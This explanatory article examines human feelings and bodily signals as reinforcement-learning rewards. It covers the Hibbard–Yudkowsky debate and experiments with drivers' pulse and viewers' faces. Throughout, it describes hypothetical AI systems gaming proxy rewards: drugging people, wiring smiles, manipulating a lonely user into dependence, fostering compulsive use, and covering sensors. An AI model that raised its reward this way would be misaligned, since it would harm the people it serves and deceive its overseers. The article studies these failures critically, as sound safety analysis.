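# Human emotional and bodily signals as a reward for AI: what they track, what they miss, and the risk of engineered addiction

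## Rewards, feelings and the signals the body gives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. Its designers have to decide what to base the reward on. In a game, it can be the score. Household robots and conversational assistants have no score, and since 2001 some researchers have proposed basing the reward on human feelings, as measured from faces, voices, pulse, brain activity or reports of mood. The proposals range from robots that learn a chore from an onlooker's face to chatbots trained on emotion scores. In each case the signal stands in for something else the designers want, such as a task done well or a life that goes well, and a system may learn to raise the signal in ways that leave people no better off. If the system acts on the same person whose feelings it measures, it may learn to raise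 the signal by making that person use it compulsively.

### How reward works

The learning system, or agent, proceeds in steps. At each step it is in some state (the position of a car, the text of a conversation so far), takes an action, reaches a new state and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training pushes the policy toward actions that increase the discounted sum of all future rewards, which McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, define in the standard way:

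R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Suppose a music service can play a catchy song, which brings only an immediate reward of 1, or an unfamiliar song, which brings only a reward of 2 after two steps. With γ = 0.9, the catchy song is worth 1 and the unfamiliar song 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, so the agent learns to play the unfamiliar song. With γ = 0.5, the unfamiliar song is worth only 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so the agent learns to play the catchy one. A designer who rewards a machine for human feelings therefore has to decide which feelings to count and how far ahead to count them.

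Mathematically, the reward can come from almost any source. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most learning algorithms assume nothing about the reward function except, perhaps, that its values are bounded. An algorithm can therefore use a count of smiles as readily as points in a game, but nothing in it corrects a badly chosen signal.

People cannot score every action an agent tries during training, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. The chatbot produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. They usually fit it so that the chance of a person preferring answer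 A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted scores.

The same method works with a bodily measurement in place of the choice. McDuff and Kapoor, for example, trained a network to predict drivers' pulse from the view of the road and used its predictions to reward a simulated car. Once such a model exists, the agent can train without a person present, but then nobody is there to react when it encounters something new.

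### Affect, valence and arousal

Psychologists use the word affect for how a person feels at a given moment. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) describes it as a simple feeling that blends two qualities. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy. Arousal is how activated the body is, from sleep through alertness to frenetic excitement. Elation, for example, is pleasant like calm but high in arousal like terror.

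Russell compares this basic feeling to felt body temperature, which a person can notice at any time without knowing what makes them hot. People have no direct access to the causes of their affect, so they guess, and they may never identify what improved their mood. Drugs can also shift affect directly. A feeling can therefore improve while nothing else in the person's life does, which is a drawback in a reward.

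In one influential model of affect, "positive affect" means feeling that is both pleasant and highly activated. Excitement is the typical example, and happiness does not count as one. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) reviewed a random sample of 140 psychology articles and found that over half of those using this model showed signs of misreading the term as covering all pleasant feelings. An engineer who made the same mistake could reward excitement and overlook contentment.

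### What the sensors measure

Seven kinds of signal recur in this research:

- Face: a camera records movements of the facial muscles and head. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* applied a standard catalogue of these movements, the Facial Action Coding System, to 45,231 videos of people's reactions.
- Voice: a microphone records sound, from which software extracts features such as pitch and tone, as *Transformer-Driven Affective State Recognition from Wearable Physiological Data in Everyday Contexts* explains.
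- Pulse: a sensor, often a finger clip, shines light onto the skin and detects the change in blood volume with each heartbeat. *An emotion recognition dataset using millimeter wave radar and physiological reference signals* describes both this device and the next.
- Skin conductance: electrodes measure how easily current crosses the skin, which depends on the activity of the sweat glands.
- Scalp voltage: in electroencephalography (EEG), small metal discs on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity, according to *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*.
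- Brain scans: functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen with a strong magnet. A lighter alternative, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines infrared light through the forehead to follow blood flow in the front of the brain.
- Self-reported mood: the person marks a scale. *Psychophysiological responses to stride frequency manipulation in men and women* used one from −5 ("Very Bad") to +5 ("Very Good") for valence and another from 1 to 6 for arousal.

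Apart from the self-reports, these are measurements of muscle, sound, blood, sweat and electricity, and inferring a feeling from them is uncertain. Skin conductance responds to emotional arousal, but *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* notes that it also responds to mental effort, attention and intense physical activity. Facial expressions are ambiguous too. According to a review of more than 1,000 published findings, reported by the Waisman Center (2019) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people scowl only about 25% of the times they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating.

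Machine learning improves the match between bodily signals and feelings, but the match remains imperfect. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets of pulse and skin conductance. Each model sorted recordings into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct; 1 is perfect. Models trained on recordings labelled by experts scored 0.76 on datasets with self-reported feelings. In eight of the 19 datasets, however, the label came from the task or film clip rather than the participant, so a model trained on them learns partly to recognise situations that researchers expected to be stressful.

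Brain measurements have similar limits. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people who watched or steered agents in simple simulated tasks. Their classifiers distinguished good from poor agent performance with an average F1 score of 0.67, but the average was only 0.46 when there were three levels of performance.

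### Why use such noisy signals?

One reason to use bodily signals is that they can provide feedback sooner and more often than the task itself. Many tasks give an agent very little reward to learn from. A driving agent, for example, may learn only that the car reached its destination or crashed, and then has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions was responsible. Bodily signals can be measured throughout the drive, and they can change before the outcome, as when a driver grows nervous ahead of a collision, or even when no collision follows. The advantage varies by sensor, since skin conductance typically responds one to five seconds after a stimulus and the fNIRS signal lags by five to seven.

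Another advantage of these signals is that people give them without effort. Ratings and demonstrations require attention, but people scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner whether or not it can learn from their reaction. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make this case in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, though they expect such reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching.

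The signals are also partly involuntary. Singh and colleagues describe pulse and skin conductance as harder to consciously control or socially mask than faces and voices. People can fake a smile, and Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a machine adapts to their facial expressions may use them to manipulate it. A drawback of involuntary signals is that people cannot deliberately use them to object.

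Finally, feelings seem close to what people care about. A click or a purchase is at best indirect evidence that something did a person good, while pleasant feeling is, on many views, part of well-being itself. This is probably the most attractive argument for using human feelings as a reward for AI, but it holds only if the signal still tracks what matters once a machine is optimized to raise it.

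### How a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. For example, a hypothetical device that keeps a person company in the evening might be rewarded for the number of smiles its camera counts in ten minutes. Its designers really care about how glad the person is a month later, on a scale from −5 to 5, to have spent the evening that way, but this is harder to measure.

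| What the device does | Smiles (proxy) | Benefit (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the news aloud | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests a walk | 2 | 3 |
| Runs a quiz | 3 | 2 |
| Sets up a call with a friend | 4 | 5 |
| Plays songs from the person's youth | 5 | 4 |
| Plays comic clips without a break until 3 a.m. | 9 | −3 |

Across the five ordinary actions, smiles and benefit have a correlation of 0.8. If the device can choose only among these, maximizing smiles leads it to play the old songs, for a benefit of 4, which is above the average of 3. If it can also play the comic clips, the same rule selects them, for a benefit of −3. Across all six actions the correlation is −0.55. The camera still counts smiles correctly, but maximizing the count now selects the one action that combines many smiles with a low benefit.

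Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define this pattern relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the companion device's base policy is to pick one of the five ordinary actions at random, it earns an average true reward of 3. Choosing the comic clips earns less, so it counts as reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

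Laidlaw and colleagues show the effect in simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes under normal driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. The penalty for commute time grew to about 25 times that of the base policy. In another simulation, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. This is perhaps the nearest parallel to a bodily signal, because the robot improves the reading without watering the plants.

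A better proxy reduces the problem but rarely removes it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, essentially only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a reward that never varies.

Designers can limit how far the agent strays from ordinary behaviour, where they know the correlation holds. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for straying and show that it should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and goal. That factor is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.87 at r = 0.5, so a weaker proxy needs a larger penalty. With a well-chosen penalty, agents beat the base policy in all five of their test environments. RLHF already includes a penalty of this general kind, because a chatbot optimized too hard against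 its reward model eventually produces nonsense. But to apply the method to feelings, designers would first have to measure how well a smile or a pulse tracks the real goal.

### The person who watches and the person acted upon

The cars in the traffic simulation can change the road without changing what counts as a good commute. A machine that learns from human reactions may be able to change the source of its own reward, depending on whether the person is part of the environment it acts on.

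An observer's signal comes from someone who watches a system do a task but is not acted on by it. Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a simulated taxi that picked up passengers and sometimes hit parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to react to how well it did. The obvious way for a taxi trained on their facial expressions to get more pleased reactions is to drive better.

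A user's signal comes from the same person the system acts on. A chatbot rewarded according to the user's mood after each reply can increase its reward by solving the user's problem, but also by flattering the user, avoiding unwelcome subjects, or fostering a dependence that makes each return to the conversation a relief. The user may be unable to tell these apart, because they cannot directly observe what causes a change in their mood.

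The two cases can use the same sensor and software. Cui and colleagues warn that others could use their method on people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, without consent, to make the messages more persuasive. Some situations fall between the two cases. A passenger's nervous pulse is evidence about how a self-driving car drives, but the car could calm the passenger with music and keep driving badly.

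When a user's signals serve as an AI's reward, the main harm at issue is compulsive use, which continues against the person's own intentions or despite harm to them. Someone who resolves every evening to stop after 20 minutes but is still typing at two in the morning is using a chatbot compulsively. Talking to one for three hours a night is heavy use, but it is not compulsive if the person is content with it and it does not harm their work, sleep or friendships.

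Researchers disagree about whether to call this "addiction". The American psychiatric manual DSM-5, published in 2013, places gambling disorder alongside drug addictions but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 does recognise a gaming disorder. Neither created a separate diagnosis for social media or chatbots. Researchers who favour the word note that these habits, like drug use, can involve loss of control and persistence despite harm. Critics object that questionnaires adapted from drug research can misclassify enthusiasm as illness, and that tolerance and withdrawal are much harder to establish for an app than for a drug. The narrower term avoids that dispute, but using it requires evidence about whether the person wanted to stop and how continuing harmed them, which hours of use cannot provide.

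## The 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving machines far more intelligent than people one basic motive, the happiness of all humans. He expected such machines within about a century and wanted to keep people safe from them. Nobody has built a machine like the one he proposed, so the debate that followed consists of arguments rather than experiments. Hibbard eventually accepted that his proposal had a serious flaw, which applies to any machine that takes its reward from the people it acts on.

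### The proposal

Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more capable machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would count as reward too. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

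Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to an average. Suppose three people's happiness is 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. The average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the least happy person dies. His model was instead a mother who values each child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it most. In 2006 he added that a machine should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so the death in this example would lower the average to 5.

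Hibbard also considered whether the machines should want human company. He thought this dangerous because people may prefer to be left alone, so he suggested rewarding the machines when people want to be with them. He expected such machines to attract company without forcing themselves on anyone. But a machine can also make people want its company by making them miserable without it, so this reward could reinforce compulsive use.

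### Why Hibbard preferred happiness to rules

The obvious alternative was a set of rules, such as the laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for robots in 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, so someone has to interpret them. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that the laws protect nobody if machines judge their own cases, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm humans if they judge them instead. He worried that a machine would act like a brilliant lawyer looking for loopholes, but thought that a machine that wanted people to be happy would have no reason to look for any.

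His other reason was that a machine can't start with a goal that exists only in words, such as "universal altruism". It has to learn a great deal before words mean anything to it, and that learning already needs a reward. Hibbard argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a long exchange on an internet mailing list, that software to recognise happy faces could be built with existing or near-future technology.

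The argument against rules is persuasive, but a happiness recogniser is also a specification, and a machine may find loopholes in it, as Hibbard's critics argued.

### The drug and the mannequins

The 2003 exchange began when Hibbard published his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation now called MIRI. One of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, challenged him to write a specific, enforceable regulation that would make advanced AI safer. Hibbard's draft covered every learning machine above a threshold of computing power, which he guessed at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each machine's only initial reward would be "human happiness", measured by software that experts in human behaviour had trained on faces, voices and body language.

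Yudkowsky answered the same day that a euphoria drug would satisfy this reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the system would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins, so years of good behaviour would be no evidence of safety. Two weeks earlier, another participant, Durant Schoon, had raised a similar worry about tiny robots that keep everyone blissful by altering their brain chemistry.

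Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would pursue immediate reward in this way. An intelligent one, he said, would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He had earlier compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows much richer. He told Schoon that drugs bring only short-term happiness and that a capable machine would learn this.

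### The smiley faces

The debate resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 proposal. He asked whether a machine with this reward would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for finding camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed the Army's tests. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days.

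In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which no picture would fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) went further and accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes this view as probably the majority opinion among lay people.

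Yudkowsky's second reply in *Two draft papers* (2006) granted that a superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley from a smiling person, but argued that its reward might still count both as happiness. The training examples may leave that open. If the positive examples are all smiling people and the negative ones are frowns, cats, boats and cars, the rules "a human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit them equally well.

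*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this argument most fully. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those images into "smile" and "not a smile". The arithmetic is easier to follow with a two-by-two image, which can take only 16 forms. If a trainer labels ten of them, the other six can still be sorted in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all consistent with every label. Which way the machine adopts depends on how it learns, and a more powerful machine does not necessarily adopt the one its trainer had in mind. According to Yudkowsky, people overlook this problem because they consult their own values when they judge that a smiley obviously does not count.

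By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 version, one set of learning processes would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by human agreement. Another would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness the first set recognised. In his second message in the 2006 exchange, Hibbard withdrew the hard-wired recogniser. Yudkowsky replied that a machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement, just as it might count smileys as smiles. Hibbard answered in his third message that people broadly agree on categories such as "human", so a capable machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

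### Which replies work?

The objections describe three failures. A machine may misclassify happiness, as when it counts a smiley or a mannequin as happy. It may produce the expression without the happiness. *Magical Categories* describes a machine that has a perfect definition of a human smile and wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Or it may change people so that they are easier to satisfy. The drug fits the second or third failure, depending on whether drugged bliss counts as happiness.

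| Hibbard's reply | Misclassified happiness | Expression without happiness | Changed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable machine can tell a picture from a person | Helps only if the reward uses that ability | No help | No help |
| It would model long-term happiness | Little help | Helps if the reward is a satisfied life, not a smile | No help |
| People keep correcting the recogniser | Helps while they can still correct it | Helps if they can see what is behind the smile | Can make it worse |

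Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about misclassification in the 2001 design. In that design, the reward comes from a recogniser that simpler machines produced earlier, and the later machine's intelligence does not improve the recogniser. Yudkowsky's first reply in *Two draft papers* (2006) was that the machine does not inspect its code for mistakes, because the machine *is* the code.

The 2004 version is an improvement because people can correct mistakes as they appear. But the machine cannot fill a galaxy with smileys early on, so nobody has occasion to tell it that smileys do not count. By the time it can, an enormous number of smileys may outweigh a few human frowns. The machine also seeks agreement from the humans it currently recognises, so if it came to recognise mannequins as human, their approval would count too. Hibbard's appeal to consensus is reasonable for familiar cases, but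 it is much less reassuring for things that nobody has yet seen or thought to label.

Hibbard's discussion of the long term, in response to the problem of faked expressions, conflated how far ahead a machine looks with what it counts. Looking further ahead does not help if the machine still counts smiles. Suppose people ordinarily smile in 30% of time steps, but the machine could spend 50 steps without any smiles developing a drug that makes people smile in every step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary life is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 and the drug only 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary life is worth 30 and the drug about 60. The machine therefore drugs people only at the higher discount factor, which gives later smiles more weight.

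Changing what the machine is rewarded for helps, and Hibbard moved in this direction. Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the 2006 exchange, objected that the machine could simply leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should be rewarded for expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He said most people see this satisfaction in someone who is active and loved and has meaningful work, but not in someone in a permanent stupor. If the machine shares that judgement, it gets no reward for wiring people to smile or drugging them. But Hibbard added that expressions of happiness may change as humans evolve, so the machine should keep relearning them from people. It would then be learning what counts as a good life from people it had already influenced.

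### Changing the person

Any machine whose reward depends on a person's satisfaction can increase that reward either by improving the person's circumstances or by altering the person so that the same circumstances satisfy them. A machine that only maximizes the reward will do whichever increases it more.

A lonely man might have a companion device that is rewarded for how satisfied he is with his life, on a scale from 0 to 1. The device could spend a year helping him make friends, after which he would rate his life 0.7. It could also spend the year gradually persuading him that friends are not worth the trouble and that the device is all he needs, after which he would rate his life 0.9. The second plan would earn the device more reward. The measurement would be accurate, since he would really be satisfied and say so honestly, and a better recogniser would confirm it. Yet he might have been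 appalled if someone had described that life to him at the start.

Changing what people want is not always bad. Therapy and education do it too, and in 2003 Hibbard looked forward to machines that would promote tolerance because tolerant people are happier. But his reward would favour such changes and manipulation alike, to the extent that they raised satisfaction.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually acknowledged that the machine would modify humans so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction", the goal he had settled on in a 2008 version. He described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with identifying it. Dewey had argued that reinforcement-learning agents will change their environment to maximize reward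 without doing what their designers intended, and the environment of Hibbard's machine includes people. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but said that his admission of the true error had made it moot.

### Letting present people judge the future

In the note, Hibbard also announced a replacement, which he set out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. It divides the work between two agents so that the machine learns what people value before it acts on those values.

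The first agent only watches and builds a model of the world, including each person's values. It chooses the computer program that best explains everything it has observed, with a penalty for length. Each extra bit must make the observations at least four times as probable. Other AI systems, which Hibbard assumes are safe and about as capable as humans, talk with people on its behalf. Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its best model and do nothing else, essentially because its observations are complete before it starts calculating and it does not predict what its report will lead to. The proof does not show how to obtain the safe, human-level systems.

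The second agent acts. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to its model of each person *as they are now*, who explores it in an interactive simulation and rates it from 0 to 1. The agent then computes

U(future) = (1/N) Σ f(rating of the future by person d as they are now)

where N is the number of people and f is a curve that rises steeply at low ratings and flattens at high ones. If f is the square root, for example, two people who both rate a future 0.5 give a U of 0.71, and two who rate it 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.63, so the agent does best by helping those who are worst off.

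The new design judges outcomes by people's values "as they are now". Under the earlier designs, the device would have used the lonely man's ratings after a year of persuasion and chosen his dependence at 0.9 over his friendships at 0.7. Under the new one, his present self might rate the dependent life 0.2 and the life with friends 0.8, so the agent would choose the friends. The agent cannot raise its score by changing his values, because the calculation excludes his later values. Hibbard also counts only people who exist when the second agent starts, so that it cannot raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

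The design also addresses the risk that a machine will tamper with its own senses, for instance by holding a picture of a smile in front of its camera. The agent computes value from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations, as *Model-based Utility Functions* had proposed, and covering the camera does not change the world being modeled.

This is probably a good answer in principle to the problem of changed people, but engineers are far from being able to build it. Hibbard offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He admits that looking at a simulated life differs from living it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a consistent set of ratings. In a 2019 comparison of his design with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he called the computation finite but not practical. The approach also needs an accurate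 model of each person. If the model is wrong, the agent may look for futures that the model rates highly but the person would not, which is another form of misclassification.

Present values also go out of date. If the agent used the ratings from 2012 forever, it would ignore everything people learned afterwards and everyone born later. Hibbard therefore suggested relearning people's values periodically, though he noted that this carries its own risks. The agent would still have no incentive to change people to make them easier to please, but its actions would change them anyway, and their altered values would become the standard at the next update. In 2019 he called it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their own values had changed.

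## Learning a task from an observer's pulse and face

Hibbard's machine would have acted on the same people whose happiness it measured, so it could have earned its reward by changing them. Researchers have since built much smaller systems that use people's reactions only to help learn a task, which largely avoids this problem. These systems usually learned something useful, but the signals were weak and often tracked something narrower than success at the task.

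### A car rewarded for calm

When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the vital organs and working muscles, so each heartbeat produces a smaller swell of blood in the fingertip. McDuff and Kapoor used this reaction to reward a self-driving car. Four licensed drivers, each with a pulse sensor on one index finger, spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps, looking for the exit. In one recording, the driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

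McDuff and Kapoor then trained a network to predict the size of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. On parts of the recordings that they had kept out of training, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, clearly better than random guessing. It predicted small pulses close to walls and in tight turns. Because a large pulse goes with calm, the prediction could serve directly as a reward:

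total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Depending on the experiment, the task reward was the car's speed, its distance from the start, or 10 points for reaching a goal. A crash subtracted 10 points and ended the run.

Suppose the task reward is speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the car has three options at some moment. With λ = 0.25, driving steadily through open space earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. The other values in this invented example follow in the same way:

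| Option | Speed | Predicted calm | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race through a narrow gap | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Drive steadily through open space | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Stand still in the open | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

If only speed counts, the car races through the gap. At λ = 0.25 it drives steadily, and at λ = 0.1 it stands still. With these numbers, steady driving is the best option when λ is between about 0.14 and 0.6.

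The real experiments followed a similar pattern. On all three tasks, cars learned faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with either alone. The best weight, λ, varied by task, but values around 0.25 worked well. At low values, the cars learned to avoid crashes early but barely moved. A driver's pulse responds to danger, and a stationary car is in very little danger, so a reward based only on stress doesn't account for the purpose of the trip.

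Someone therefore has to restore that purpose by choosing λ. McDuff and Kapoor could compare different weights because their simulator also measured the task reward. A household robot has no such score, so its designers would find it much harder to tell whether they had made it too timid.

Phasing out the calm reward is one way to reduce the problem. In another experiment on the speed task, predicted calm made up the whole reward in the first run, half in the second and about 1% by the 95th. These cars went longer without crashing than cars with a fixed λ of 0.25. The pulse may therefore be most useful at the start of training, when a car has learned little about avoiding crashes.

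McDuff and Kapoor also tested whether their network had learned anything more than the distance to the nearest wall by replacing predicted calm with the formula 1 − e^(−distance). The pulse-based car earned more task reward and drove longer between crashes than the car that used the formula. They believe the network had also learned to recognise other dangers, such as turning at high speed. That is plausible, but they tested only one formula, and it levels off quickly. If the distance is in metres, the formula gives 0.63 at one metre and 0.95 at three, so it barely distinguishes three metres from ten. A better handwritten rule might have done as well as the pulse-based reward.

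The evidence also comes from very few people. The main results use a network trained on one driver, a 31-year-old man, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar data from the other drivers' networks.

Strictly speaking, these people were drivers rather than observers. The recordings were complete before the car began to train, so it could not raise its reward by soothing or manipulating anyone. It could still exploit errors in the network, for example by steering toward views that the network wrongly rated as calm.

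### A taxi and its audience

Cui and colleagues had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi move around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and the taxi's earnings and losses changed their pay. To provoke reactions, the researchers made the taxi switch at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. The viewers knew that a camera was recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi.

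Software measured the movements of each viewer's facial muscles and head. A network used a few seconds of these measurements to estimate the probability that the taxi had just met an object worth +6, −1 or −5. The network received no information about the taxi's position or actions, so that it could work with a different machine.

A single reaction is weak evidence, so the method combines many. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network estimates from the viewer's face a 50% chance that the event was worth +6, a 30% chance of −1 and a 20% chance of −5. If the taxi began with no information, it now assigns a 50% probability that passengers are the valuable objects. After two such reactions, the probability is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 66%, and after five it is 92%. This calculation treats the errors as independent, so a viewer who laughs at every crash would mislead the taxi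 more each time.

The network ranked the three kinds of object better than chance on sessions held out of training. Cui and colleagues then tested it live. Because of the pandemic, they recruited ten friends, who watched at home without pay or practice. The taxi updated its estimates from their faces and used them to drive. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a randomly driving taxi would. In seven, it ended up favouring estimates that lead to the best driving, but it became confident of them in only three. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but ten friends of the researchers are not a representative sample of the public.

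The network also worked to some extent on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin. They earned $2 when it put in a can and lost $1 when it put in any other object. The researchers used the network to score how positive the viewers' faces looked during each of eight movement sequences, then ranked the sequences by score. Kendall's τ between this ranking and the true one was 0.70. This rank correlation is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 on average for random guesses and −1 if every pair is reversed. But the network had trained on these same people's faces, and the researchers averaged the scores across viewers, so the task would be harder for a robot with one unfamiliar owner.

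Six of the authors served as judges to test how much people could learn from the same reactions. Each watched one session from every viewer, with the objects disguised as coloured squares, and tried to rank the objects by value. Their average τ was 0.209, equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best judge scored 0.569 and was the only one clearly above chance, while the worst scored −0.176. Cui and colleagues take the best judge's success as evidence that the faces contain enough information to rank the objects. That seems right, but most people apparently can't extract it reliably.

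The viewers' faces were also a better guide to whether an event was good or bad than to how large it was. Individual gestures around a $1 loss looked much like those around a $5 loss. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles were common but not clearly linked to either, so a taxi with a simple rule to seek smiles would have learned little from these viewers.

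### Exaggerated faces, sketches and smiles

A much larger study suggests that faces are easier to read when people make an effort. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 498 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum who trained a character in a Mario video game by pressing one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove. The researchers then tested whether a network could identify which key a visitor had pressed from two seconds of video around the keypress. Random guessing was right about half the time.

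| What the visitors were told or shown | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a leaderboard of family or friends | 73% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions, with the leaderboard | 78% |

People who knew that their faces were meant to serve as feedback exaggerated their expressions. This weakens the argument that people give such signals without effort. Competition also made people's faces more expressive, perhaps because they cared more about the result.

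Li and colleagues tested learning from faces only after the visits, when they replayed the recordings and replaced each keypress with the network's guess. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, the character did little better than with random feedback. At 78% accuracy, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when every guess was right. The test was fairly easy, because the network judged only moments when a visitor had chosen to give feedback. A robot in a home would also have to work out which smiles were responses to it.

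Smiles can improve a product meant to please the viewer. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 computer-generated sketches of things such as cats and crabs. They trained one network to predict the reactions and another to steer the sketch generator toward drawings predicted to produce more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration. In a blind comparison, 79 people chose the retrained generator's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, which gave the retrained generator 62% of these choices.

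This worked even though many of the smiles had nothing to do with the quality of the sketches. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing, at their own faces on the webcam feed, or at a sketch no better than a scribble. These smiles probably did little harm because they occurred with good and bad sketches alike. They would matter more if a system could learn to cause them, for example by drawing ridiculous scribbles. People's expressions also grew sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same expression may mean different things early and late in a session.

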